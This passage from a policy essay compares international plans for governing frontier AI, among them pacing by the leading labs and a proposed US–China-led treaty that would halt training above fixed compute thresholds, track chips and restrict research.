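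Some of the distrust is directed at the companies. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu wants everyone to have frontier AI in an "open and cheap way" and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. He adds that he has to keep working because other companies would build the same models without him. American companies give much the same reason for not slowing down alone. One engineer does not speak for Beijing, but a pacing plan without benefit sharing would not address his complaint.

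American critics worry about the opposite problem. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sees a slowdown as a benefit to Beijing. If American laboratories lead by six to nine months, a single 90-day wait could use up a third to a half of that lead. This is close to the worst case, because developers could continue other work while they waited, but the loss would recur with each much stronger model.

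The reply is that a lead is worth having only if the leader can use it, for example to make its models safe. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) also questions how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard is arguing against Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead, but his argument supports Amodei's policy, because if a small lead brings little military power, losing it would matter little. Bauschard still agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

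A more ambitious slowdown would begin with an agreement between the two governments. Rodriguez and Cox present one such proposal, called Plan A, which would spread power over the technology widely and keep each step reversible. They describe a future in which only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, even with the slowdown.

### A halt to the most advanced development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping development until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. Their November 2025 draft would put the United States and China in charge of a council that decides by consensus, so either could block a change. Other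 countries could join the agreement, and some could later join the council.

The draft's main limits apply to civilian and military developers alike.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using listed methods |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
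| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited above 10²³ operations |
| Keeping chips with more than the capacity of 16 H100s together | Allowed only at monitored sites |
| Research towards more capable general-purpose AI | Restricted |
| Running existing models, and building safe AI for specific tasks | Allowed |

The limit on chips makes the limits on training easier to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an owner who stayed below the chip limit could not realistically exceed the training limit. The training limit is low by recent standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations.

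The restrictions on research are harder to accept, and Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. But they cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to monitor its training under the plan. Inspectors would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills.

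Hospitals and companies could keep the AI they have, and developers could still work on products such as self-driving cars. Members could also receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out could not get AI chips, and would face sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could disrupt the project, though they might attack a data centre by mistake.

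Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has drawbacks. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would lose its lead. Inspectors might learn secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they argue that the present race is worse because it could leave control of superintelligence to between one and ten people.

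The case for a halt rests on the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that no other industry could operate with such a risk. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make a great difference. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough to solve the problem of controlling superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable way to tell who is right.

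Compliance would be hard to verify. A few hundred H100s could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, and about a million of the world's AI chips may be impossible to trace. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could complete more than 3,000 runs of that size in the same time. Scher and colleagues would search for chips through sales records, power use, compulsory reporting and spying, and they expect the limits on research to make hidden chips less useful. But inspectors would also need physical access to large groups of chips, including military ones, and neither the United States nor China is likely to allow that.

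AI's progress since 2025 may also have made the draft's controls inadequate, because they mainly cover training. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would also have to control how people run existing models. If Amodei's account of 2026 is right, AI can already do this work or soon will, so an up-to-date agreement would have to be more intrusive and leave fewer uses unrestricted. Scher and colleagues would say that this is a reason to act sooner.

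They acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding limits as political support grows. The US–China incident channel could be an early step of this kind, though neither government has described it as a step towards a halt.

### The plans compared

Pacing is closest to current policy, partly because the White House Accord already encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Pacing also offers the least to countries without frontier developers.

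| Plan | Military use | Benefit sharing | Reliance on verification | Distance from present policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip coalition | No specific limit on members' armies, but outsiders lose access to chips | Extensive, with several forms for members to choose from | Moderate: inspections and reviews of national regulation | Moderate: export controls exist, but common safety rules and payments do not |
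| Joint US–China laboratory | Both armies could use the same model | Equal between the two countries, with nothing for others | High: each side needs to know what the other has kept back | Very large: it would reverse export controls and merge rival companies |
| Project open to many countries | Could make access depend on limits to military AI | The main purpose | High: the project would have to monitor how members used its models | Large: existing funds are far too small |
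| Pacing by the leaders | No specific limit | None beyond what markets provide | Moderate at home, but high if China takes part | Small for evaluators, larger for compulsory waits, and very large for a deal with China |
| Halt | Limits new models for armies and civilians alike, but not the use of existing ones | Access to permitted AI for members | Very high: inspectors must find chips and monitor research | Very large: neither government supports it |
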